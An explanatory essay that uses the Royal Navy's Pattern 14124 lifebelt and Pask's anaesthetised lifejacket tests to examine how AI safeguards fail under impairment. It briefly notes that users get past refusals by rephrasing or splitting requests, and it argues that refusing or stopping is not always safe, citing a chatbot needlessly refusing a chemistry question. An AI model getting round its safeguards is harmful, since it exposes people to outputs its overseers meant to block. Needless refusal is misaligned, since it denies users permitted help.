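# Safeguards for the incapacitated case: the Admiralty Pattern 14124 lifebelt and AI safety measures under impairment

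## What it means for a safeguard to fail safe

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harm when something goes wrong, such as a lifejacket, a lock or a filter on the output of an AI system. The Royal Navy's inflatable lifebelt of the Second World War, Admiralty Pattern 14124, protected a sailor from drowning only while he could hold up his own head. An AI safeguard may likewise depend on an ability that is lost in the emergency the safeguard is meant for.

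An impairment is any state in which a person or system has lost part of its normal ability, through damage, confusion, lost information or unfamiliar conditions. Engineers were designing machines for impairment long before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. They call a device fail-safe when its failure leaves the whole system in a state that does little or no harm. A device that breaks down every month can still be fail-safe. The harmless state is called the safe state, and the system falls back to it when it cannot continue normally, for example by stopping or refusing.

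### The air brake and the permission list

Railway air brakes come in two versions, one that fails with the brakes off and one that fails with them on. In the simpler version, known as straight air, a compressor on the locomotive fills a tank. When the driver opens a valve, air runs down a pipe to a cylinder on each carriage and pushes a piston, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes instead of pushing the pistons, and the driver has no train brakes.

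In George Westinghouse's automatic brake, a loss of air pressure applies the brakes. Each carriage carries its own reservoir of compressed air, which is filled from the brake pipe, and the brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe stays up. When the pipe pressure drops below the reservoir pressure, a valve on the carriage connects the reservoir to the brake cylinder, and the stored air applies the brake. The driver slows the train by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a train breaking in two also lets air out, and applies the brakes faster. On a long train the drop might reach the rear carriages too late, so each valve responds to a sudden fall in pressure by also venting the pipe at its own carriage, which speeds up the drop along the train. The brakes work after a burst hose even if nobody notices it or decides what to do about it.

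A safeguard fails open if it lets the dangerous action through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks the action. The straight air brake fails open, because the train rolls on, while Westinghouse's automatic brake fails closed, because it stops the train.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is "fail-safe defaults", meaning that the system should deny access unless it finds a permission. Suppose a company's computer holds a list of the people who may open the salary file. If a clerk leaves a name off by mistake, somebody entitled to the file cannot open it and complains the same morning. If the list instead names the people who may not open the file, the same mistake lets somebody read the salaries without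 permission, and quite possibly nobody finds out.

Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for refusing access by default. First, the designers of any large system will have given some objects too little thought, and the default determines how those objects are treated. Second, people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses access, but in normal use they may not notice when it wrongly grants access. A safeguard that fails open therefore tends to stay broken for longer.

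### When closed is not safe

A safeguard that fails closed does not always fail safe. When a fire cuts the power to an electric lock on an office door, the lock may either release or hold. If it releases, the people inside can get out, but a thief can also get in. If it holds, the files stay secure, but the people inside may die. The designer has to choose between these outcomes in advance.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives two definitions of "fail-safe" and calls them opposing design alternatives. In the first, a synonym for "fail-secure", a system stays secure when it fails, even if something or someone comes to harm. In the second, the system protects data, property and life, even if the failure lets an intruder in. Shirey advises writers of Internet standards to define the term whenever they use it. The entry *fail safe* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards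 institute, gives only the second definition, which is the one that suits a lifebelt. Some hardware avoids having to choose. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) gives the example of an emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets insiders leave in an emergency.

The computer scientist Fabio Massacci raises the same difficulty with the 1975 principle itself in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*. He finds that it tacitly assumes people use a computer in order to use information. If so, denial is harmless, because a person whose request fails can still see everything she could see before. The assumption no longer holds once software controls physical objects. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack swamped the internet connection of a heating system. The controllers could not reach their server and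 kept rebooting to restore the link until the heating shut down. Residents spent a freezing week before technicians disconnected the system by hand. Massacci's other example is the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019. Its pilots tried and failed to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. The software denied them control, and in that sense followed the rule "deny by default", but it put the aircraft into its final dive.

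AI systems have the same problem. If a chatbot refuses a chemistry question that only sounded dangerous, a student loses a few minutes. But if it refuses to keep talking with someone who has just described a plan for suicide, or if a driverless car stops on a level crossing, the fallback itself may cause harm. Whether refusing or stopping is safe depends on who is relying on the system at that moment and what for.

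### One event that causes the danger and removes the protection

An explosion that throws a sailor into the sea may also knock him unconscious. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event creates a danger and disables the protection against it, or disables several protections at once. The nuclear industry has studied it closely because a reactor's safety depends on several barriers and backup systems that are supposed to fail independently. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), a guide to instrumentation and control equipment in nuclear plants, includes the version most relevant to the lifebelt, in which a failure disables a protective function and simultaneously starts the event it is meant to protect against.

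On the IAEA's account, several components fail together when they share a hidden fault and something triggers it, usually an operating condition that nobody anticipated or tested. Spare copies are a weak defence against this. Pumps wear out at different rates, so a second pump will probably still be working when the first one stops, but identical software in two channels will give the same wrong response to the same input. The usual remedy is diversity, meaning a backup that works on a different principle. The IAEA recommends it with some reluctance, since it makes the plant more complicated and leaves open which system to trust when two disagree.

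Protective equipment in a reactor is on standby nearly all the time. If a fault sets it off without cause, that is a nuisance, but the operators see it at once, whereas a fault that keeps it from activating produces no alarm and stays hidden until the next test or accident. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same observation about unnoticed access, though the consequences in a reactor are much more serious. A good record in normal service is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will work in an emergency.

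### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers feed the network examples instead of writing its behaviour as rules. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

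Training happens in stages. During pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, which learns to predict how each passage continues. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Developers filter some harmful material out of the text beforehand, but the model still absorbs much that they would not want it to repeat to everyone, and pre-training gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests.

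That tendency comes from post-training. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to behave well and to refuse requests it judges harmful.

Safety training adjusts weights in the same network that translates and writes code, rather than adding a separate mechanism, so whatever disturbs those weights may also disturb the refusals. The safeguard also seems more like a list of prohibitions than a list of permissions, because the model answers unless something about the request marks it as harmful. By Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning, such a safeguard should fail open, and the failure is likely to go unnoticed. But this is only an analogy, and a network may not fail the way a list does. Damage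 that stops the model from refusing a request for a nerve agent may also stop it from giving a coherent answer.

Many developers supplement refusals with a guard model, a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of another model and flags or blocks harmful content. Whether a guard model fails safe depends partly on the software around it. If the guard crashes or takes too long, that software can withhold the answer or deliver it unchecked, depending on a choice an engineer made, perhaps without realising it was one. The International AI Safety Report (2025), in its Second Key Update, describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring to limit the effect of any single failure, a strategy called defence in depth. The nuclear experience suggests that layers add protection to the extent that they fail for different reasons. A guard model trained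 on data similar to that of the model it guards could miss the same unusual request.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, instead of only answering in text. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a company's files. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The International AI Safety Report rates the risks of agents as higher because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. For example, a person can ignore a bad answer after reading it, but an agent may have deleted files before anyone looks.

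An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the examples or conditions on which a system was trained. For a language model, an input can be off-distribution for one stage of training but not for another. Pre-training takes in a large share of everything people have put online, while safety training uses far fewer examples. A request can therefore be familiar enough for the model to answer well but unlike anything it learned to refuse.

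### Three questions

For any safeguard, whether a rubber belt or a filter, we can ask which ability it relies on, what removes that ability, and what happens then.

Westinghouse's brake, which has a very good reputation, is fail-safe against a burst hose but not against an empty reservoir. It relies on air stored in reservoirs, and repeated braking on a long descent can use up that air, since a long train may need eight to ten minutes to recharge fully. The brakes then weaken, and if the pressure in the pipe has fallen too far, even an emergency application may not work and the train runs away. A slow leak can also defeat the brake, because the emergency valves respond only to a sudden drop in pressure. This happened before the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Quebec in 2013. No safeguard is fail-safe against every failure, so anyone who calls one fail-safe ought to be able to name the failure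 they mean.

In an AI system, the ability a safeguard depends on may belong to the model, such as recognising that a request is harmful, or to something outside it, such as a person who is watching or a server that responds. An impairment can remove this ability without an attack, though an attacker may cause or exploit one. The International AI Safety Report notes that users can still sometimes extract harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. That differs from impairment because those users are looking for gaps in a safeguard that otherwise works.

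The last question is harder to answer for a language model than for a sailor. The sea is just as dangerous whether or not the man in it is conscious. But an impaired language model is often itself the source of the danger, and one that has lost all its abilities can do very little harm. The worrying impairment is a partial one that removes the model's refusals but leaves its other abilities intact. Users may be slow to report it because the model still seems to work.

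## The Admiralty lifebelt and why unconscious sailors floated face-down

The Admiralty lifebelt, Admiralty Pattern 14124, which some writers call a life ring, was an inflatable rubber tube that a sailor wore round his chest. The National Museum of the Royal Navy's *Royal Navy issue life belt*, a catalogue entry for a belt of the 1940 pattern, describes a navy blue belt with a hessian sleeve, blue securing tapes and a rubber tube for inflating it by mouth. The entry gives no pattern number, but the description fits. The type was in use before the Second World War, as the Science Museum Group's *Lifebelt, inflatable, rubber* is a British navy belt from 1910–1918 with canvas straps and a brass valve.

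It is not certain how high on the body sailors wore the lifebelt. The Admiralty told Parliament that it went below the armpits, but the naval museum's second *Royal Navy issue life belt* has two tapes to tie round the waist.

The wearer inflated the belt by mouth, so he had to be conscious. If a blast threw him overboard unconscious with the tube still flat, the belt gave him no lift. Even a conscious man might have struggled to inflate it in cold water. According to Transport Canada's *Survival in Cold Waters* (2003), a review by the sea-survival specialist Chris Brooks, someone who falls into cold water gasps, then breathes about four times as much air as normal for two or three minutes. Brooks thinks it quite impossible to put on a lifejacket in that state, and blowing one up cannot be much easier.

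### How the belt came into service

The Royal Navy entered the Second World War in 1939 without having issued its sailors any personal flotation device. According to Brooks's account in the Transport Canada review, the Admiralty reissued Pattern 14124 after Admiral Woodhouse personally intervened. It had rejected the belt as unsatisfactory halfway through the First World War. The Royal Navy used the belt until 1945, and the Canadian and New Zealand navies used it for part of the war. Brooks does not say why the Admiralty had rejected the belt, so his account does not show that the Navy already knew what happened to unconscious wearers.

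The story also rests largely on Brooks. The historian Stephen Bradley repeats it in an article on safety in the Royal and merchant navies, but he takes it from Brooks. Bradley adds in *Safety* that the Navy's own personnel research committee later condemned the belt. Parliament's official record, Hansard (1948), partly supports the story. In it, Commander Maitland, a Member of Parliament, said that thousands of officers and men had died at the start of both world wars because the ships had no lifebelts on board. The Admiralty's spokesman answered that "it has never happened before", which may refer to the deaths or to the peacetime issue of belts that Maitland was asking for.

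Whatever the shortage was, it did not last. In July 1940 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the Navy, told Parliament that all naval personnel had inflatable rubber lifebelts. According to Hansard, he thought it unnecessary to give them the life-saving waistcoats that merchant seamen were about to receive.

*New Naval Lifebelt* (New Zealand Herald, May 1940) describes a rubber belt that the Navy Office in Melbourne had designed and the Admiralty had adopted for all its seagoing personnel. Australian factories had already filled orders for 20,000 belts for the Royal Navy's China and East Indies squadrons and 10,000 for the Australian navy. As with Pattern 14124, the wearer inflated the belt by blowing into a small tube, but he could fix this one firmly to his chest, which according to the report would keep his head above water. It cost about a shilling more than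 "the old type of waist tube".

The paper gives no pattern number. If Brooks is right that Pattern 14124 dates from the First World War, it must be a different belt from the Australian one, and could be the old waist tube that the Australian belt was meant to replace. But the belt the Admiralty described to Parliament in 1942 sat below the armpits, which sounds more like the Australian design. The Navy may have used both. Ministers spoke only of "the naval life-belt", so their statements may cover either type.

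### The Admiralty's defence

In October 1942 Major Profumo, another Member of Parliament, asked whether the Navy's lifejacket was as efficient as the self-inflating one that the Royal Air Force issued for flights over the sea. George Hall replied for the Admiralty that it was, but said the two services' different conditions made comparison very difficult. A sailor had to be able to wear his belt continuously at action stations, the crew's battle posts, without it hindering his duties. Hall called the belt "quite satisfactory for its purpose" (Hansard, 1942). Profumo also suggested a bright colour to help rescuers, but Hall answered that the belt sat too low on the body for anyone to notice its colour.

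The requirement for continuous wear was sensible. A cork jacket was too bulky to work in, so sailors would have had to find it and put it on after the ship was hit. Bradley cites a post-war finding that 70 per cent of the merchant ships sunk by enemy action went down within 15 minutes. By May 1943, according to Hansard (1943), the Admiralty's standing instruction was that sailors should always wear their belts at sea, except in the tropics, where a commanding officer could let them keep the belts close by instead. Ships also carried cork jackets for boat work in rough weather.

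Hall judged the lifebelt by its convenience on deck, and nobody in the exchange mentioned an unconscious wearer. His comparison with the air force was fairer than it looks, because airmen were also drowning face-down in their lifejackets, which were much more buoyant.

### Warnings from two passenger ships

In 1914 the liner *Empress of Ireland* sank in 14 minutes off Rimouski, in the Gulf of St Lawrence, and 1,012 people died. According to Brooks in *All You Need to Know About Life Jackets*, there were enough lifejackets, but many people could not find them in the dark and the hurry. Many of those who had put one on were found floating face-down. The disaster supported the Admiralty's later insistence on continuous wear, but it also showed that wearing a lifejacket was not enough to keep a person's face out of the water.

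In 1928 the steamship *Vestris* sank off Chesapeake Bay, killing 112 people. Brooks writes that the dead were wearing cork-block jackets and, again, were floating face-down. The US Navy had by then added a head support to its own lifejackets, and the captain of the USS *Wyoming* recommended the same for commercial ones. In 1929 governments met to revise the international convention on safety at sea, first drawn up after the loss of the *Titanic*, but they left the lifejacket standard unchanged. The standard required 15.5 lb of buoyancy but did not specify how high above the water the wearer's mouth and nose should be.

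There were also warnings about cold. Lawrence Beesley, who survived the *Titanic*, observed that people in lifebelts had died of cold in calm water, although the official cause of death was drowning. In April 1926 a Member of Parliament asked the government about passengers and crew who had died of exposure while wearing the regulation lifebelt. The minister sent him a copy of a 1922 report (Hansard, 1926). These warnings concerned civilian ships, and it is unclear how much of this reached the people who chose the Navy's belt in 1939.

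### Why an unconscious body turns face-down

The fullest explanation comes from E.C.B. Lee, a former naval officer who worked on the belt's replacement after the war. He and his colleague George Nicholl collected testimony from people who had watched others drown or be rescued, and Lee explained the mechanics in a 1965 paper, which Transport Canada reprints.

Lee begins with a man in still water without a lifejacket. The air in his lungs, stomach and upper intestine holds up his trunk, but his arms and legs are denser and sink until they hang straight down from the shoulders and hips. Sea boots make the legs hang more heavily. The spine bends forwards much more easily than backwards, so the trunk curls over the hanging limbs. The neck muscles no longer hold the head up, and the chin drops towards the chest. The man comes to rest with his upper or middle back at the surface and his face under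 water. According to Lee, some women float face-up instead because of where their bodies carry fat.

A lifejacket has to overcome this tendency. Lee states the condition in terms of the metacentre, which naval architects use to work out whether a ship will capsize. When a floating body tilts slightly, the centre of the lift moves. The metacentre is the point where a vertical line through the new centre crosses the line through the body that was vertical before the tilt. The body swings back if this point is above its centre of gravity and rolls over if it is below. For a man in a lifejacket, Lee wanted the metacentre below the centre of gravity when he lies on his front, so that he rolls over, and above it when he lies on his back, so that he stays face-up.

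The designer achieves this mainly by choosing where to put the buoyancy. A force's turning effect is its size multiplied by its distance from the point the body turns around, so Lee placed the lifejacket's centre of lift as high and as far in front of the chest as possible. The neck needs some support behind it to keep the head from drooping, but he kept this small because lift behind the body works against the turn.

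The Admiralty lifebelt met neither requirement. A tube of even thickness round the chest has about as much buoyancy behind the body as in front, so it supports a man on his front much as it does on his back, and which way he lies depends on his limbs. The sides of the tube also resist rolling, because whichever side dips deeper gains lift and pushes back. The belt was too low as well, ending below the armpits with no buoyancy behind the neck and head. If a man tied it round his waist, it was even closer to his centre of gravity, which is slightly more than halfway up the body, and had even less leverage.

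An unconscious man might also hang upright in the belt for a while. Lee considered this the most dangerous posture in waves, because an upright body bobs more than one lying back, and the mouth and nose keep going under. A conscious man can compensate by lifting his chin and timing his breathing.

### How much lift the belt provided

Brooks gives the belt's buoyancy as 9.5 lb (4.3 kg) in the Transport Canada review and as about 8.5 lb (3.9 kg) in his chapter on lifejackets, and he does not explain the difference. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so the belt displaced roughly 3.9 to 4.3 litres. It was inflated by mouth and would have had less lift if the wearer ran out of breath before filling it.

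Lee calculated how much buoyancy a lifejacket needs by considering the man who floats worst. A lean man in calm sea water keeps his mouth and nostrils clear only if he has breathed in as deeply as he can. (Lee's text calls the thin man light for his size and the fat man heavy, which seems to be a slip, since fat floats.) When the lean man breathes out fully, he loses about 4.5 litres of volume, the full capacity of a breath, and his face goes under, so the lifejacket must supply those 4.5 litres. Raising the rest of his head and his neck out of the water as a safety margin takes another 1.7 litres, for a total of 6.2 litres.

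| | Lift (lb) | Water displaced (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty lifebelt, lower figure (Brooks) | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Admiralty lifebelt, higher figure (Transport Canada) | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Needed to clear a lean man's mouth and nostrils (Lee) | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| The same with a safety margin (Lee) | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| International standard for passenger ships | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Cork jacket, in Royal Navy service until the 1930s | 25 | 11.3 |

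On either figure the belt is 0.2 to 0.6 litres short of the minimum, and about 2 litres short of the total with a margin. Lee's totals leave out the weight of waterlogged clothes and boots, and they assume that the whole lifejacket is under water, although part of it usually sticks out and provides no lift. Water in the lungs adds more weight. A drowned man weighs about 9 lb in water, which is roughly the belt's entire lift.

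But these figures describe the worst case. A man of average build floats upright with his mouth just above the water after an ordinary breath, and in British tests only about 2 per cent of servicemen sank in salt water. Almost any conscious wearer therefore had more buoyancy than he needed.

More buoyancy in the wrong place would probably not have saved unconscious sailors. The cork jackets of the *Vestris* did not keep faces out of the water. The air force's inflatable lifejacket, the Mae West, had about 35 lb of buoyancy when inflated, some four times as much as the belt, and rescuers still found pilots face-down in it. The position of the buoyancy was the belt's more serious fault, although position and amount are connected. Lee found that it takes more buoyancy to turn a man over from his front than to keep him safely on his back, so the belt's 9 lb may have been too little to turn him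 over wherever the designer put the air.

### How cold water disabled the belt's wearer

The belt depended on its wearer being conscious, but cold seawater could make him unconscious. Water carries heat away from the body much faster than air does. According to a chart in *Sea Survival Training* (Sherratt, 1988, *Journal of Naval Engineering*), a person becomes unconscious at a body temperature of about 30°C, seven degrees below normal. Transport Canada reports that, on average, the heart does not stop until body temperature falls below 24°C. Between these temperatures the man is helpless but alive, and a lifejacket that held his face clear of the water could keep him breathing until a ship arrived.

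A survivor is at risk of drowning well before he loses consciousness. Frank Golden, a specialist in survival at sea, noticed that standard survival predictions did not match laboratory measurements. According to the predictions, half of clothed men in lifejackets would die within one hour in water at 5°C, two hours at 10°C and six hours at 15°C. Yet laboratory volunteers' body temperatures fell by only two or three degrees in the same time, which should not kill anyone. Golden concluded that the men at sea were drowning. A survivor has to work to keep his back to the waves, and after a drop of two or three degrees he is weak, semi-conscious and losing the will to go on. He turns into the waves and breathes in water. Lee thought that survivors would rather face the waves and time their breathing, but that also takes conscious effort.

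This is the kind of common-cause failure that nuclear engineers try to design out. The sinking put the man in danger of drowning, and the cold then removed his protection against it.

The Navy's other life-saving equipment also depended on a sailor's strength. The Carley float, its standard raft in both world wars, was an oval tube with ropes round the outside and an open grating for a floor. The sick could sit inside with water up to their waists, while most of the men held on to the ropes, up to their necks in the sea. A man who is losing consciousness cannot hold a rope, and cold weakens the hands early. In one experiment in the Transport Canada review, swimmers lost about a quarter of their grip strength in water at 10°C. Cold could make both the raft and the belt fail, so they were not independent protections.

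The belt usually failed only after a delay, though, which counts in its favour. Lee estimated that a clothed man with military equipment can stay afloat by his own efforts for about five minutes. A belt that kept him up for an hour before the cold overcame him gave a rescue ship an extra 55 minutes to find him, but it gave no extra time if an explosion knocked him unconscious at once.

### What the death figures can show

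In 1946 a committee under Admiral Talbot reported on why so many of the Navy's men had died at sea. Later writers cite its report but disagree on what it found. In his chapter on lifejackets, Brooks writes that 30,000 to 40,000 officers and men died at sea during the war, a third of them in action and two thirds (20,000 to 27,000) by drowning afterwards. In the Transport Canada review, he writes that more than 30,000 men died after escaping from their ships. Sherratt puts the Navy's total losses at over 50,000. Of these, about 45,000 had abandoned ship, and two thirds of that group (about 30,000) died after some time in the water. It seems likely that "over 30,000" was the number who died after leaving their ships, and that Brooks treated it in his chapter as the total for all deaths at sea.

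The disagreement about the cause of death matters more for the belt. Brooks blames drowning and poor equipment. According to Bradley, the same report named hypothermia, a dangerous fall in body temperature, as the main cause, and Sherratt also stresses cold. Bradley and Transport Canada agree that the report found the Navy's lifebelt inadequate.

A larger Medical Research Council study by R.A. McCance and colleagues, published in 1956, drew on survivors' statements about 448 sinkings with 27,000 people on board. About 68 per cent survived, and most of those who died did so before reaching any kind of raft. Cold was the main cause of death, according to *Lifeboat "Not Adequate" As Wartime Shipping Safeguard* (1956), a report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. McCance also found that 17 per cent of people rescued from water at 10°C or below died within a day, while nobody rescued from water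 above 20°C died. A better lifebelt would not have helped people who died on the deck of a rescue ship. Nearly all the ships were merchant vessels, whose crews had cork jackets, so the study offers little direct evidence about the Navy's belt.

Part of the dispute is over how to classify these deaths. If Golden is right, cold can cause a man to drown, and one doctor will record drowning where another records hypothermia. A lifejacket that kept his face out of the water would have saved him if help came before his heart stopped. Otherwise, it would only have delayed his death.

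None of these accounts includes a count of the men who died because the belt let them float face-down. Nicholl and Lee recorded many eyewitness accounts, but their original reports seem to have disappeared, although Nicholl published most of his findings in a book in 1960. The bodies are ambiguous evidence because a man who died of cold with his face clear of the water could have rolled forward afterwards, and rescuers would have found him in the same position as a man who had drowned. To tell the two apart, somebody had to watch a living but unconscious person float, and the anaesthetist Edgar Pask volunteered to be the subject of such tests during the war.

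## Tests on an anaesthetised man and the self-righting lifejacket

Edgar Pask worked for the Royal Air Force, whose rescue crews kept finding airmen dead and face-down in their lifejackets. Enever (2005), in *Edgar Alexander Pask*, writes that nobody had ever investigated how well those lifejackets worked. According to Taylor (1998), in *Professor Edgar Alexander Pask*, Pask knew that a conscious person could never accurately imitate an unconscious one. A volunteer asked to go limp in a swimming pool holds his breath when his face goes under, and the air in his lungs floats him higher. He may also stiffen his neck without meaning to. The lifejacket would then seem to work better than it does.

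Pask therefore went into the water under a general anaesthetic. Robert Macintosh, the head of the Oxford anaesthetics department where Pask had worked before joining the air force, directed the anaesthesia and often gave it himself.

### Keeping an unconscious man alive in a pool

Once Pask was asleep, Macintosh passed a tube through his mouth into his windpipe. An inflatable cuff round the tube sealed the windpipe, and packing in the throat also helped keep water out. Pask breathed ether and air through a very long double tube that led to the poolside. This gas-filled tube would have floated and might have held up his head, so the team wound solder wire round it until it neither floated nor sank. In some tests they also gave him a muscle relaxant.

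Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for *Pask film no. 5*, one of the surviving reels, mentions three cameras, two above the water and one below. The water in that film was still and at 30°C. The team also tested lifejackets in salt water and used a pool at Elstree film studios to imitate rough weather, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *What We Did During the War*. The waves were up to a metre high from trough to crest. For the rough-water tests in Wellcome Collection's *Pask film no. 2*, Pask wore battle dress and winter clothing under the lifejacket, as an airman would have.

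The team filmed each lifejacket in its normal floating position, and then a swimmer turned Pask's face into the water to see whether the lifejacket would turn him back. Wellcome Collection's *RAF Mae West* describes this procedure for five garments. A lifejacket is self-righting if it can turn an unconscious wearer from face-down to face-up. One that keeps a man on his back only if he starts there would look adequate until the swimmer turned him face-down.

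Pask went to hospital after each experiment to recover. He often sank completely, which increased the risk of pool water reaching his lungs.

Without a lifejacket, the anaesthetised man sank to the bottom, which Brooks says surprised everyone. In the British tests on servicemen, only about 10 per cent sank in fresh water. Transport Canada credits Macintosh and Pask with finding that an unconscious man sinks in fresh water if he is breathing lightly, because he has less air in his lungs. Unconsciousness can therefore reduce a man's buoyancy as well as his control over his head, and a lifejacket that supports him while he is awake may not have enough lift once he passes out.

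### What each garment did

The team tested the air force's inflatable Mae West and 19 other garments. Descriptions of the tests and films give these results:

| Garment | Effect on Pask | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy tubular belt | Repeatedly failed to turn him from face-down | Taylor |
| RAF Mae West | Turned him face-up, though waves lapped over his face | Wellcome Collection |
| Mae West with a proposed change | Kept his face above the waves | Wellcome Collection |
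| Board of Trade lifejacket, used on merchant ships | Failed to keep his head out of the water | Taylor |
| Full buoyancy suit | Left him face-down | Wellcome Collection |
| Modified Canadian air force waistcoat | Left his face under water, even without waves | Wellcome Collection |

Wellcome Collection's *Applications of anaesthesia in physiological research* describes a later compilation of the footage, probably from the 1950s. According to the compilation's captions, most of the lifejackets would have drowned the serviceman wearing them, so the navy belt was one of many bad designs. The buoyancy suit also failed, even though it covered the whole body and presumably had far more lift than the belt. This supports the view that the position of the lift matters at least as much as the amount.

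Brooks writes that the German lifejacket performed far better than anything the Allies wore. One of the garments on film is a German waistcoat with a chin support. After the battleship *Bismarck* sank in 1941, the commander of the first U-boat to reach the scene saw at least 40 bodies floating face-down in lifejackets. The German navy responded immediately by adding head support and improving the self-righting. After the *Empress of Ireland* sank, the authorities had failed to take the position of the bodies seriously.

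The results for the Mae West are harder to reconcile. Taylor reports that it floated Pask satisfactorily and righted him, yet Brooks says that rescuers found pilots face-down in fully inflated Mae Wests, and that these deaths prompted the research. Perhaps some pilots wore theirs loosely, or air trapped in their clothing kept them from turning. Others may have drowned face-up as waves washed over them, and rolled over later. The tests show that a Mae West could right one man in a pool, but it could still have failed some pilots at sea.

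Pask was the subject of every test. When he tested methods of artificial respiration in 1943, he was 31, weighed 65 kg and smoked 60 cigarettes a day. A fatter man or a woman might have floated differently in the same lifejacket, so the tests are better evidence of how the garments compared than of how many wearers each would have saved. But the belt failed repeatedly, in the way one would expect from its shape.

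### When the Navy could have known

The date of the tests matters because it determines whether they came before George Hall told Parliament, in October 1942, that the navy belt was quite satisfactory. Brooks dates the tests to 1940/41, and Taylor dates Pask's work on lifejackets and protective clothing to between 1943 and 1945. The Wellcome Collection's entry for a film among Macintosh's papers, *The design and testing of life jackets; artificial respiration, 1942*, gives a date between the two.

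The work probably went on for several years. Brooks's references include a 1943 report by Macintosh and Pask on how an unconscious body floats, and another from 1944 on eight types of life-saving equipment. The film that includes the navy belt may be later still, since its captions mention a muscle relaxant and Enever writes that Pask obtained some early curare, one such drug, in 1945. If these dates are right, Hall probably had no test of the belt on an unconscious man to consult. Wartime secrecy kept the results out of the civilian journals until *The testing of life-jackets* (Macintosh and Pask, 1957) published them.

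### Unstable face-down, stable face-up

Macintosh and Pask concluded that an unconscious person should float face-up, leaning back at about 45 degrees, because this posture was most likely to keep the airway clear and waves off the face. E.C.B. Lee also favoured a compromise between floating upright and lying flat. He thought hanging upright was the most dangerous posture in waves, but a deeply unconscious man who lies flat on his back may choke or suffocate when his tongue falls back.

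The design rule that followed is the one Lee expressed through the metacentre: unstable face-down, stable face-up, with most of the lift high and in front of the chest. The strength of the turn is the righting moment:

righting moment = lift × lever arm

Lift is a force measured in newtons (N), and a pound of lift is about 4.4 N. The lever arm is the horizontal distance between the line along which the lift acts and the body's centre of gravity. When a man lies exactly face-down, the lift in front of his chest is directly underneath him and the lever arm is zero. He is unstable in this position because, if a wave tips him slightly, the lift moves out to one side and rolls him further. The lever arm grows as he rolls, until he is on his side.

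Suppose the lift acts 0.2 metres in front of his centre of gravity and a wave tips him by 30 degrees. The lever arm is then 0.2 × sin 30°, or 0.1 metres. The lower figure for the Admiralty lifebelt's lift, 8.5 lb, is about 38 N, and a 35 lb lifejacket provides about 156 N. At the same arm, the moments are:

- 38 N × 0.1 m = 3.8 newton metres
- 156 N × 0.1 m = 15.6 newton metres

The second lifejacket exerts about four times as much torque on him. If his hanging limbs and wet clothes resisted the roll with, say, 6 newton metres, only the second would turn him over from face-down.

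These figures are only illustrative, and they make the belt look more effective than it was by putting all its lift in front. In the real tube, the lift behind the body would largely cancel the moment from the lift in front, however much air the tube held. Transport Canada notes that very little buoyancy can right a person if it is in exactly the right place and the lifejacket fits so tightly that it moves with the body.

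### From a naval vest to an international rule

The Canadian navy was the first of the belt's users to replace it on a large scale. The Canadian War Museum's *Royal Canadian Navy Life Vest* describes a 1943 pattern whose collar kept an unconscious wearer's head out of the water. It also had a red light for rescuers to see and a pad to protect the groin from underwater explosions. The museum attributes the improvements to "bitter experience" and does not mention Pask, so the Canadians may have reached the design independently.

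The Royal Navy waited until 1952 to introduce Admiralty Pattern 5580, an inflatable lifejacket that came out of research following the Talbot Report. According to a history by the Lloyd's Register Foundation (2023), the designers intended it to float sailors face-up and to be worn all the time in action. Hall had defended the old belt because a sailor could work in it, and the new lifejacket kept that advantage. The US Navy introduced a copy in 1955, and Pattern 5580 was still in service in 2007.

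Civilian rules changed after the government allowed Pask to declassify his data. In 1960 the international convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) first required lifejackets to be self-righting, 46 years after rescuers had found the *Empress of Ireland*'s passengers face-down. A British standard, BS 3595, followed in 1963 and allowed inflatable lifejackets to be approved for the first time. It required 30 lb of buoyancy, which the standards body later raised to 35 lb.

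A lifejacket can keep the wearer afloat and turn them over without holding the mouth well clear of the water. In 1983 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, therefore set a minimum of 120 mm for freeboard, the height of the mouth above the surface. Brooks lists this requirement with a five-second limit for righting the wearer.

### Going back to conscious volunteers

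Pask tested lifejackets on a wearer who could not help himself, rather than one pretending to be helpless, and started from the position in which a helpless man would drown. Taylor thinks it unlikely that anyone would have been allowed to repeat this after the war, when people knew about the Nazi experiments on prisoners at Dachau. Lifejacket approval has therefore relied on conscious volunteers and test procedures meant to make them behave as if they were unconscious.

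The MAIB, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, has reprinted two versions of the IMO's recommended test. In the older one, at least six people each swim three gentle strokes and then relax with their heads down. The lifejacket must bring the mouth clear of the water within five seconds and hold it at least 120 mm above the surface. Each person then repeats the test after breathing out.

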